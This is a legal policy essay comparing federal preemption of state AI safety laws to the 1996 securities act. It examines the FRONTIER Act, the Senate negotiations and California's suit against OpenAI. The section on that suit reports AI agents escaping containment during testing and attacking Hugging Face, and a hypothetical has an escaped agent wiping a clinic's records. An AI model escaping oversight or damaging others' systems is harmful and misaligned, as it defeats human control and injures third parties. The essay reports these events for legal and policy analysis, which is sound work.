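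In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asks states in the meantime to pass laws that mirror one another, built on safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits. He warns that anything more risks "policy creep", and says that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. If states followed this advice, Congress would have little to preempt. OpenAI would be subject to these rules, so it has an obvious interest in keeping them uniform and few.

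### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, with two more Republican sponsors and one more Democrat, pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill replaced the draft's single large category of developer with tiers, each adding duties to those of the previous tier. The thresholds below come from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026); revenue and AI spending are measured over the previous 36 months.

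| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier to assess whether safety measures are adequate |

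The bill also gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days under a provisional order and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other route. This limit did not apply to state officials. The provisions followed an episode in June, when the administration used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

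Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) preempts state laws based on their function, whereas the earlier draft preempted laws on model development. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or verification of how a developer handles those risks, and incident reporting. The auditing category includes any requirement that a developer obtain approval before training or releasing a model, so a state could not set up a licensing system for frontier models.

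The savings clause preserves:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulation of the use or deployment of AI, as long as it puts no substantive obligation on developers about training, evaluation or release;
- laws that protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI;
- rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

The narrower wording changes the outcome for several of the disputed statutes. The comparison below is based on the two texts, and no court has ruled on either.

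| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Main duties displaced | Main duties displaced |
| California AB 2013, training data summaries | Displaced | Probably kept, since it does not concern catastrophic risk |
| California SB 942, marking AI content | Partly displaced | Kept |
| Colorado SB 26-189 and Texas TRAIGA | Disputed | Kept |
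| Idaho's chatbot law | Disputed, probably kept | Kept |

SB 53's protection for employees who warn about catastrophic risks would probably also survive the July bill, because whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas the bill preempts. The June draft had a federal whistleblower section, which Bullock thought added little because it covered only reports of lawbreaking. The July bill has no such section, an omission that ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes.

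The bill at least partly satisfied some of the draft's critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its "narrower preemption" in a statement that Trahan's office circulated. ARI also considered the bill an improvement but still opposed the preemption of state safeguards.

In the narrower wording, "new" obligations could mean obligations beyond those in the federal act, or obligations that a state adopts after the act passes. On the second reading, SB 53 would survive. A court would probably choose the first, because Trahan's summary describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and section 9 bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. But the summary may not be enough, since the court in *Lindeen* did not enforce a limit that appeared in an accompanying document but not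 in the statute.

The FRONTIER Act also leaves gaps between what it preempts and what it requires. For example, a developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over the past three years counts as a large developer in California and must publish a safety framework there. It would fall short of the bill's $1 billion spending threshold, so the bill would not require it to publish a framework, and California could no longer require one. Conversely, a startup with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have to publish a framework under the bill but not in California.

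A new Under Secretary of Commerce could widen the first gap without going back to Congress, because the bill lets that official raise the revenue and spending thresholds by rule. Higher thresholds would exempt more companies from the federal framework and audit duties, while section 9 would still keep states from imposing their own. This power resembles the SEC's authority to define a qualified purchaser, but when the SEC used its authority, it attached new protections to Tier 2.

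The July bill would preempt fewer state laws than the draft, but Section 9 has no expiry date, so it would displace those laws permanently, as the 1996 act did. The draft's preemption expired after three years, which, according to Trahan's office, would have forced Congress to return to the subject.

A state attorney general could still sue a developer for breaking the federal rules, and could opt in to receive audit and assessment reports. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The attorney general would normally have to notify the US Attorney General before filing. A state could not file a case while a federal case over the same violations was pending, and a state case already under way would pause until the federal one ended. Only the federal government could enforce an emergency order.

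Section 5 of the bill also limits state law, though a reader looking for preemption might miss it. It protects a licensed verifier from nearly all lawsuits, under federal and state law, over a catastrophic risk in a model it has assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model that had passed its assessment helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital might still sue the developer under state law, but it could not sue the verifier for careless work.

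In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a July statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors said that their uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. It would do so only for the three subjects in section 9 of the bill. A company that also makes hiring tools or chatbots would still have to comply with laws in Colorado, Idaho and any other state that passes them.

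### The Senate talks and the November election

Senators were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill. According to Stan, who relayed a Reuters report in September, the talks involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

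A duty of care would go further than disclosure, because a company that honestly disclosed bad precautions could still breach it. In securities terms, it is closer to merit review than to a prospectus requirement. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text, so outsiders could not tell which laws it would override or what authority states would keep. The negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

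In November the Democrats won control of the Congress that starts in January 2027, and the House proposals changed direction. On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to her news release on Targeted News Service. The updated act would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal rules, as would another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, according to its outline.

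With that change, the federal standard would become a floor. A developer would still have federal duties, but New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports if the federal one were longer, and California could strengthen SB 53. Securities law worked roughly this way from 1933 to 1996. A floor is simpler to apply to deadlines and penalties than to laws of different kinds. If a state required an outside audit and the federal rules required a more detailed public report, it would be hard to decide which was stricter.

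The July bill, H.R. 9925, will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so supporters of any version will have to introduce a new bill. They will also need the signature of President Trump, whose administration has pressed for preemption since 2025. A federal floor may also lose them Republican votes. According to Bullock, Obernolte accepted real federal duties in the original deal and Trahan accepted broad preemption. The new version keeps the duties but drops most of the preemption.

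## What an AI statute built on the securities model would contain

None of the AI bills in Congress copies the structure of the 1996 act, but the act's main provisions translate fairly directly to AI. The table assumes that Congress wants federal safety rules for the most capable AI models to replace state rules on the same subject.

| 1996 act | AI counterpart | What Congress must decide |
|---|---|---|
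| Covered securities | Covered models or developers | How to identify them, and whether a rule-breaker stays protected |
| Ban on state registration | Ban on state licensing and pre-release approval | Whether the ban also covers training and testing |
| Ban on state conditions on offering documents | Ban on state control of safety disclosures | Which statements count as disclosures |
| Ban on state merit review | Ban on state safety standards for covered models | Whether a court order counts as a standard |
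| $25 million line between large and small advisers | Size test for developers | Who regulates companies below the line |
| Notice filings | Copies of federal safety reports sent to states | What states may do with them |
| State power over "fraud or deceit" | Savings clause for state enforcement | Which harms besides deception it covers |
| No expiry date | Permanent or temporary ban | When states get their powers back, if ever |

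The core of such a statute might bar any state law, rule, order or other administrative action that, directly or indirectly:

1. requires a license or approval for a covered model;
2. requires, prohibits or puts conditions on safety disclosures by the model's developer;
3. prohibits, limits or puts conditions on training, testing or releasing the model because of a judgment about its safety.

The statute would also contain a savings clause in the 1996 wording. A state attorney general would keep the power, "consistent with this section", to investigate and bring enforcement actions under state law over "fraud or deceit" in connection with a covered model.

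### The drafting choices

The 1996 act defines its preemption by security rather than by company, so listed shares are exempt from state registration but the company that issued them still has to obey state employment and consumer law. An AI statute could likewise preempt state regulation of particular models and their development, and leave the same developer's chatbots and hiring tools under state law. If Congress defined the preemption by developer instead, courts might extend it to everything those companies do with AI.

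Congress would also need a test for which models the federal rules cover. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in state laws is easy to apply, but developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, and federal rules that used it would not cover those. The Senate bill would instead apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. According to Stan, Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have such models. A capability test targets the danger more directly, but a developer might not know which rules applied until it had trained and tested a model, whereas a securities issuer can usually tell before it sells anything.

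An AI statute could protect from state law only those developers that had filed their current federal reports. Securities law has set similar conditions. Under *Earthboard*, an issuer that fails to meet the conditions of Rule 506 loses its protection from state law. For its first three years, the 1996 act also let states withdraw that protection from issuers that refused to pay fees. Without a filing condition, a developer could ignore its federal duties, and no state could apply its own rules while federal officials decided whether to act.

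The ban on licensing has to specify which stage of a model's development or use it covers. The June draft of the Great American AI Act defined "deploy" as making a model available "for use, copying, or combination with other software", according to *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*. A developer can run a model for months, and even connect it to the internet, before making it available in this way. If the statute barred states only from setting conditions on release, they could still regulate training and testing.

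Congress would have to specify which statements count as safety disclosures. The 1996 act gave the SEC six months to define which documents were "prepared by or on behalf of the issuer". An AI regulator would face harder cases, such as a blog post about a new model or an executive's remarks in an interview. A broader definition would leave states with fewer statements they could act against without proving fraud.

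A size test covers different companies depending on what it measures. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, proposes two tests in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, his plan for federal preemption. Developers that spend enough on AI research would have to disclose how they evaluate and reduce the risks of their most advanced models. Developers whose language models have enough monthly users would have to publish a specification of how they intend the models to behave. Ball's examples are Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research but plans no public product until it has built a superintelligence, and Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots but probably spends too little on research to meet the first test. A test based only on revenue, such as the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53, could miss a company like Safe Superintelligence.

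Companies below the federal threshold also need a regulator. Home states usually regulated advisers too small for the SEC, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring safety frameworks even from some developers with no federal duty to have one. A statute closer to the 1996 model would displace a state duty only for developers with a matching federal duty. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) recommends the same approach by subject. In its example, a federal act with transparency duties and whistleblower protections for frontier developers would displace only state laws on those two subjects.

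The 1996 law lets states require copies of federal securities filings "solely for notice purposes". If Congress applied the same limit to AI safety reports, a developer could object when a state attorney general used its report as evidence, so Congress should expressly permit that use. The 1996 law also lets states suspend sales of a security when required filings are missing. An equivalent power for AI would let a state shut off a widely used model over missing paperwork, and a fine would probably make more sense.

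The 1996 ban on state registration has no expiry date. Ball proposes a three-year ban on new state laws aimed at AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The federal transparency duties he proposes would be permanent. Bullock likes the time limit but thinks even three years may be too long, because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before he wrote. He suggests that two years might work for narrow categories of law.

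A permanent ban gives developers certainty, but states would need a new act of Congress to undo a mistake. A temporary ban ends unless Congress renews it, but companies have to plan for state laws that may come back. A ban on *enforcing* state laws leaves them on the books, so states could enforce them again if the ban ends, and a legislature could meanwhile pass a law that takes effect the day after. Ball's ban on *enacting* laws would prevent legislatures from doing that but, read literally, would leave existing laws in force.

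### Six cases

| State action | Result | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a safety framework | Displaced | "requires", in the disclosure clause |
| License to release a model | Displaced | "license or approval" |
| Duty on deployers not to discriminate | Survives | "training, testing or releasing", which leaves out use |
| State suit over false safety claims | Survives | "fraud or deceit" |
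| California's suit against OpenAI | Survives in part | "testing" and "fraud or deceit" |
| Private negligence claim | Probably survives | "law, rule, order or other administrative action" |

The AI statute would override SB 53's duty to publish a framework by barring states from requiring documents as well as from restricting their use. The 1996 ban on document conditions covers only restrictions on the use of an issuer's offering documents. It didn't need to mention requiring new ones, because states had demanded disclosure through registration, which the act banned separately. SB 53 has no registration step, so if Congress copied the 1996 wording exactly, California could argue that it was still free to demand a safety document of its own.

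The statute would most clearly preempt a state law that requires a license to release a model. Its ban on state safety standards would also preempt a law that required no license but outlawed the release of any model the state's experts judged unsafe. The state could still decline to buy such a model for its own agencies, since that would not restrict anyone else.

State discrimination law would still apply to a deployer, such as a Colorado employer whose hiring tool is built on a covered model and ranks older applicants lower, because the employer is using the model rather than training, testing or releasing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that this division between development and deployment doesn't work, because developers do the core safety work, including fixing a biased model. The best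 repair is often for the developer to fix the model. But the employer can also check the rankings, have people review them, or stop using the tool, so the law doesn't force anyone to retrain the model.

A state law requiring developers themselves to remove bias from hiring models would be at greater risk of preemption. It would put a condition on training, and a court would have to decide whether that condition was based on "a judgment about its safety". Congress could settle the question by defining safety to mean catastrophic risk.

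If a developer advertised that its staff watch every test of its AI agents, but nobody watched at weekends, a state could sue over the false safety claim and win an order barring the developer from repeating it. But the words "Consistent with this section" would probably prevent the state from using the case to dictate the full contents of the developer's safety framework.

The negligence claim is the hardest, because the savings clause covers only state officials. Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing and wipes a clinic's records, and the clinic sues the developer for the cost of restoring them. The claim is preempted if the three prohibitions apply to it, which depends on whether "law, rule, order or other administrative action" includes duties that judges have developed case by case.

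The word a federal statute uses for the state rules it displaces can determine whether people may still sue under state negligence law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the statute displaced any state "law or regulation" setting a different boat safety standard, and the Supreme Court allowed a negligence suit over a motor without a propeller guard. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the statute displaced state "requirements" for medical devices that differed from the federal ones. The Court blocked a patient's suit over a burst catheter because the federal regulator had approved the device and "requirement" included duties under negligence law.

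The 1996 wording is closer to the boat statute's, so the clinic would probably keep its claim. The developer could still argue that large damages awards "indirectly" put a condition on testing. The June draft avoided that argument because, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, it would not preempt common-law remedies.

### *California v. OpenAI*

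In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

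OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, failed to follow its own policies, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

Other allegations concern OpenAI's conduct and don't depend on its public statements about safety. Bonta says the company knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, but still ran them in a flawed test environment after leaving out or removing the safeguards it builds into its public models.

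Bonta relies on two older laws that were not written for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and its public nuisance law lets officials stop activities that endanger a community. He wants civil penalties and court orders. The Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the suit as an effort to force changes in how the company does business.

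An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI took the problem seriously (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Florida's attorney general had filed a similar suit in June, alleging that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

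Under the hypothetical statute, Bonta could sue over the misleading assurances, but his claims about unsafe testing would probably fail. The third prohibition bars a state from putting conditions on testing because it judges the models unsafe, and an order requiring stronger containment would do that. The *Capital Research* decision supports this reading, because California's suit there survived only under the fraud clause, which would not save a nuisance claim. Bonta would have a much better chance if the prohibition covered only the release of models, because OpenAI was still testing these models.

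The savings clause could also narrow Bonta's investigation. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If his office could investigate only fraud, OpenAI could argue that it need not answer questions about an incident on which it had made no public statement.

The suit would have had better odds under the June and July House bills, because both would preserve generally applicable state laws. An order to hire an outside auditor might conflict with the July bill, but an order to contain agents during tests probably would not.

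### Why saving fraud is not enough

A clause that saved only "fraud or deceit" would curtail state enforcement, because many harms from AI involve no deception. Fraud covers much more of what goes wrong in securities markets, where the usual victim is an investor who bought on false or incomplete information. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, did not depend on its believing OpenAI's assurances, and its systems would have been just as exposed if OpenAI had announced in advance that nobody was watching the tests.

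A biased tool that rejects a job applicant, or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself, causes injury whether or not anyone lied about the product. A clause that let states act only against fraud would also reward developers for promising very little, since a state would find few statements to prove false in a vague safety plan.

How much authority states would lose depends on the breadth of the ban. The hypothetical statute does not preempt state laws regulating deployers, so a state could enforce a discrimination law against them without relying on the savings clause. But if Congress combined a savings clause limited to fraud with a ban as broad as the 2025 moratorium, states could do little about AI beyond punishing fraud.

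The 1996 act lets states keep more power over brokers, whom they can pursue for "unlawful conduct" as well as fraud. An AI version covering unlawful conduct by developers would give Bonta a good argument for keeping his nuisance claim. But each state decides what is unlawful, so a state could ban releasing a model without a license and then claim that the clause saved its licensing law. The words "Consistent with this section" would prevent that, but OpenAI would cite the same words against an order to change its testing.

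The 2012 crowdfunding note in the U.S. Code is even broader because it preserves "other State authority to take enforcement action" against anyone using the exemption. In an AI statute, the same language would protect Bonta's whole suit from preemption. It would also revive Stephen Cutler's worry that states could use lawsuits to obtain rules they could not enact.

Most AI preemption proposals save "generally applicable" law, which would protect nuisance and unfair competition claims because those laws apply to every business. But *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock, 2025) reports finding no cases that do much to clarify what the phrase would mean for AI, and predicts that it will stay unclear for years. For example, if a state amended its computer crime law to mention AI agents, a developer could argue that the law was no longer general. The phrase also would not protect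 a new state law written specifically to require the containment of agents.

A clause meant to preserve state enforcement should therefore spell out more. It could preserve private claims such as negligence and the power of state officials to investigate and enforce general law, naming consumer protection, civil rights and public nuisance as examples. It could also bar courts from requiring a state license or approval, which would protect the central federal rule. Developers would lose some uniformity, because courts in different states might order different precautions. In 1996 Congress accepted a similar loss of uniformity for brokers, whose treatment of customers still falls under state law.

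### When states enforce a federal standard

States can also enforce rules they did not write. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) generally requires websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. The act displaces inconsistent state law, but it lets a state attorney general sue in federal court on behalf of the state's residents when a company breaks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule issued under the act.

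Federal officials keep some control over these cases. A state must normally notify the FTC before suing, and the FTC may join the case. While the FTC has its own case pending, no state may sue the same defendant for breaking the rule. In 2019, Google and its subsidiary YouTube paid $170 million, including $34 million to New York, to settle claims by the FTC and New York under the act.

The 1996 savings clause, by contrast, preserves state enforcement of state law. A state legislature can strengthen its own fraud statute, and no federal agency can weaken it. Under COPPA, a state contributes lawyers and investigators but cannot raise the federal standard. If the FTC relaxed its rule, the states could enforce only the weaker version. Sponsors who say an AI bill keeps a role for state attorneys general could mean that states may enforce their own laws or that they may enforce only the federal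 standard.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act took the COPPA approach, letting attorneys general sue large developers that did not follow their published frameworks. If OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor every test, Bonta could have sued over a breach of that promise without proving that it misled anyone. He could not have used this provision if the framework had omitted the subject. He alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, but a company need not put all of those in a public framework. To act against unsafe testing in every case, a state would still need its own law or a federal duty of care that it was allowed to enforce.

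### Preempting states without commanding them

Under the anticommandeering rule, Congress may displace state law, but it may not order states to pass laws or carry out federal programs. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a 1992 federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting. Congress had not made sports betting a federal crime in itself. New Jersey repealed its own ban for casinos and racetracks, and the sports leagues sued.

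The leagues defended the statute as ordinary preemption. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the Court that a preemption provision must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private parties rather than states. The betting provision failed the second requirement. It gave casinos and gamblers no federal rights and imposed no federal duties on them. It only barred state legislatures from allowing betting, which in practice meant ordering New Jersey to keep a ban it no longer wanted.

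The test depends on what a provision does, so a federal law can pass even if its text addresses states. Alito's example was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, whose text bars states from enforcing laws on airlines' prices, routes or services. In substance, it gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to federal limits.

Section 18 of the Securities Act, as the 1996 act rewrote it, passes this test for the same reason. It gives an issuer the right to sell covered securities without state registration, while other federal laws regulate what the issuer does. It does not tell any state to repeal or pass a statute. Montana can keep its registration law and apply it to securities that are not covered, such as a local brewery's shares. The act permits states to require notice filings but does not make them accept any. The provision that state fees "shall continue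 to be collected" at their 1996 levels resembles a command to states, but it is better read as requiring issuers to pay, because the same paragraph lets each state change its fees.

An AI statute could fail the test that the 1996 act passes. If Congress provided that no state may allow the release of a model that has not passed a federal safety test, a state with no law on the subject would have to enact one, and Congress cannot require that. Congress could lawfully achieve the same result by forbidding developers to release such a model.

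Congress also could not require state officials to review the safety reports they receive or inspect developers' laboratories. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made local police run background checks on gun buyers. States can volunteer for such work, or Congress can pay them to do it, so any reporting system should let each state choose whether to take it on. Congress would face a similar objection if it dictated which AI systems a state's police or schools must use. The July bill avoids this objection by letting states set rules for their own purchases and use of AI.

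A bare moratorium is a closer case. Opponents could compare it to the betting law, because it orders states to stop regulating and puts no federal duty on developers. Supporters could cite the airline act, which also freed companies from state rules without replacing each one. The supporters probably have the better argument if the text protects developers from the application of state law. They would have more trouble with a clause like the one in Ball's summary, under which no state law of certain kinds "may be enacted", because that wording addresses legislatures. Congress could reduce the risk by exempting developers of covered models from state licensing and safety standards, and by listing in the same section the federal duties that apply instead.

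## Whether the conditions behind the securities division exist for AI

When Congress divided securities regulation in 1996, the SEC had 62 years of practice and already oversaw most of the market over which the states were losing authority. Issuers sold the same securities across the country. States had regulated them since 1911, so Congress knew what it was displacing. The fraud law it left in place was well developed, and the states kept their fees and plenty of work. Of these five conditions, only national scope clearly holds for AI, since training and releasing a model is a national activity.

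### A federal regulator with experience

The nearest thing AI has to an SEC is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center tests models and works on standards, but it does not license or penalize companies. In June 2026 a House committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

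House members asking for more money put the center's 2026 appropriation at $10 million (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027 (NIST, *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) raised that figure to $28 million in June. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated what the center would need to do everything the administration has assigned to it.

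| Annual funding for the center | Amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| The same, with part of a loan from a federal technology fund | $15 million |
| Administration's original request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all its assigned work | $84 million |
| The UK's spending on its own center, scaled to the US government's budget | $850 million |

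The requested amount would pay for little more than IFP's minimal version of the center, which could run basic tests but do little work with industry or other countries. Texas's securities regulator alone spent about $8 million in fiscal 2025.

NIST's AI program, which includes the center, had 93 positions in fiscal 2026, and the request would add 34 at the center. NIST budgeted salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000 for the new research scientists. IFP assumed about $195,000 for technical staff and thought senior researchers would cost more.

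The center is also unsettled. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. NIST had told Congress that the center would publish four reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027, or eight with the extra money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by August the center had stopped publishing its evaluations and members of Congress were asking why. In November the center was still operating on $10 million a year.

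The center's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Some observers think the move could bring the center more attention and money, while critics fear that politics could influence its findings. Kratsios told Obernolte at a House hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). His own office's entire budget is $8 million a year, according to the House Science Committee (2026), so it has little to share.

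Federal control of AI could make sense even if the federal government is not ready for it today. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines how Congress handled earlier technologies. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that federal agencies will find it much easier than states to hire people who can evaluate advanced models, and that the federal government already has national security experts. Congress has built this kind of capacity before. The Food and Drug Administration now employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Few states could do anything comparable. Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn companies expecting lighter federal rules that critics accuse both agencies of slowing innovation more than safety requires.

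Congress left state securities laws in force while it built the SEC and for decades afterward. An AI statute that immediately displaced state safety rules would depend on its federal regulator from the first day. The 2012 transfer of investment advisers to state supervision shows the danger of giving a regulator more work than its staff can handle.

Private bodies might fill part of the gap, as they did in securities. In the autumn of 2026 the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out a voluntary accord with six frontier developers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, may let the industry form a self-regulatory organization to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The obvious comparison is the National Association of Securities Dealers, the brokers' self-regulatory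 body in 1996, but it worked under a federal statute and the SEC's supervision. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority. AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose, according to *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

Supporters of preemption can also answer that Congress does not always replace the state rules it displaces. In 1996 it ended state review of private placements under Rule 506 without adding federal review. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. Congress also cut back federal regulation of them because it thought competition would serve passengers better.

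Congress had decades of experience with airline regulation by then, and it kept the ban narrow. Bullock lists some of the state laws the ban left alone, including laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licenses. Congress also left air safety with the Federal Aviation Administration, which it had created in 1958. The 1978 act is therefore a precedent for freeing AI companies from state price controls, if any state imposed them. It offers much less support for removing state safety rules before federal ones exist.

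### A national activity

In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, makes a detailed case for treating AI development as a national matter. A large training run can take months and cost a great deal of money, and Frazier argues that labs cannot afford a separate one for each of the 50 states. If California changed how a model was trained, people in Ohio would therefore get the Californian model, even though they cannot vote in California.

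The main obstacle for Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in cramped pens, even though the ban also affected producers in other states. But Frazier points out that a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, while a lab cannot divide a training run that way.

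This difference is real, but it may not be enough to make state AI laws unconstitutional. The Court did not accept large effects outside a state as sufficient reason to strike down its law, and its reasoning did not depend only on whether farmers could separate their pigs. Congress does not need to settle that question, because it can preempt a state law that would otherwise be valid, as it did in 1996 after states had regulated nationally sold securities for 85 years.

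The economics of AI models support Frazier's position on training. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that models cost a great deal to develop and relatively little to serve to each customer, and that one model can support many products. In such a market, the savings from uniform rules outweigh the value of letting each state choose its own. A model resembles a mutual fund in that the company offers much the same product in every state.

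However, the frontier safety laws that states have passed do not require different training runs. California, New York and Illinois mainly require published plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. A developer could probably satisfy all three with one safety plan. New York's original bill came closer to what Frazier fears, since it would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk. The state later amended it to follow California's approach.

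A national market can also function with some variation in rules. When Congress preempted state rules on vehicle pollution in 1967, it let California alone seek a waiver to set its own. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that carmakers learned to work with two standards but not more. Frazier's own model bill, which would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, would let states apply for waivers if their policies did not burden other states.

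AI use is often local. In Frazier's example, a school district's policy on when teachers may use AI affects nobody outside the district. A company can also vary its product after training, for instance by showing a disclosure only to users in Idaho. Frazier would leave most rules on use to the states and encourage them to police unfair and deceptive practices.

The hard cases are local harms that begin during development. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, a critique of the White House's March 2026 framework, argues that states would be left treating symptoms if they could regulate only use. Its example is a state law requiring developers to audit training data for bias before releasing a model. That law protects local job applicants, but it also regulates how a company prepares a national product. AI agents that adjust their own parameters while they work further blur the boundary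 between development and use.

Frazier's bill leaves fine-tuning for local purposes to the states unless its "primary effect" is on the product sold nationally. A judge would have to decide what the primary effect was. The 1996 act is easier to apply because anyone can look up whether a share is listed on an exchange. AI models do have a national market, but Congress would have more trouble separating it from the local activity around it than it had with securities.

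### A long record of state regulation

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, warns against deciding too early which level of government should regulate what. His best example is electricity. In the 1880s, when electricity first reached American homes, it came from plants no more than a few miles away, and cities handled most regulation. States began to take over in 1907. Alternating current then made it practical to send power much farther, and courts struck down state rules on sales across state lines. Congress responded in 1935 by giving a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while states kept authority over retail sales.

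Bullock argues that nobody could have drawn that line in the 1890s, because the interstate grid did not exist. If a law like the 2025 AI moratorium had applied to electricity then, federal officials would have been left to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines. He makes the same point about airport noise, which legislators could not have sensibly assigned to a level of government a few years after the first flight.

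Congress has sometimes acted sooner than it did with securities, though. The table lists some examples, mostly from Fu and Phillips-Robins.

| Subject | Early state action | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Securities registration | Kansas law, 1911 | 1996 |
| Vehicle pollution | California limits, early 1960s | 1967 |
| Nutrition labels | Bills in numerous states, late 1980s | 1990 |
| Labels on genetically modified food | Vermont law, 2014 | 2016 |
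| Frontier AI safety | California law, 2025 | Proposed |

Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for federal preemption is after state laws have started to conflict but before they have become entrenched. They did not think state AI laws had reached that point in September 2025. Forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow. For example, 22 states had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and 17 had restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Three states have since passed frontier safety laws, which makes federal action more timely, but those laws are still similar to one another.

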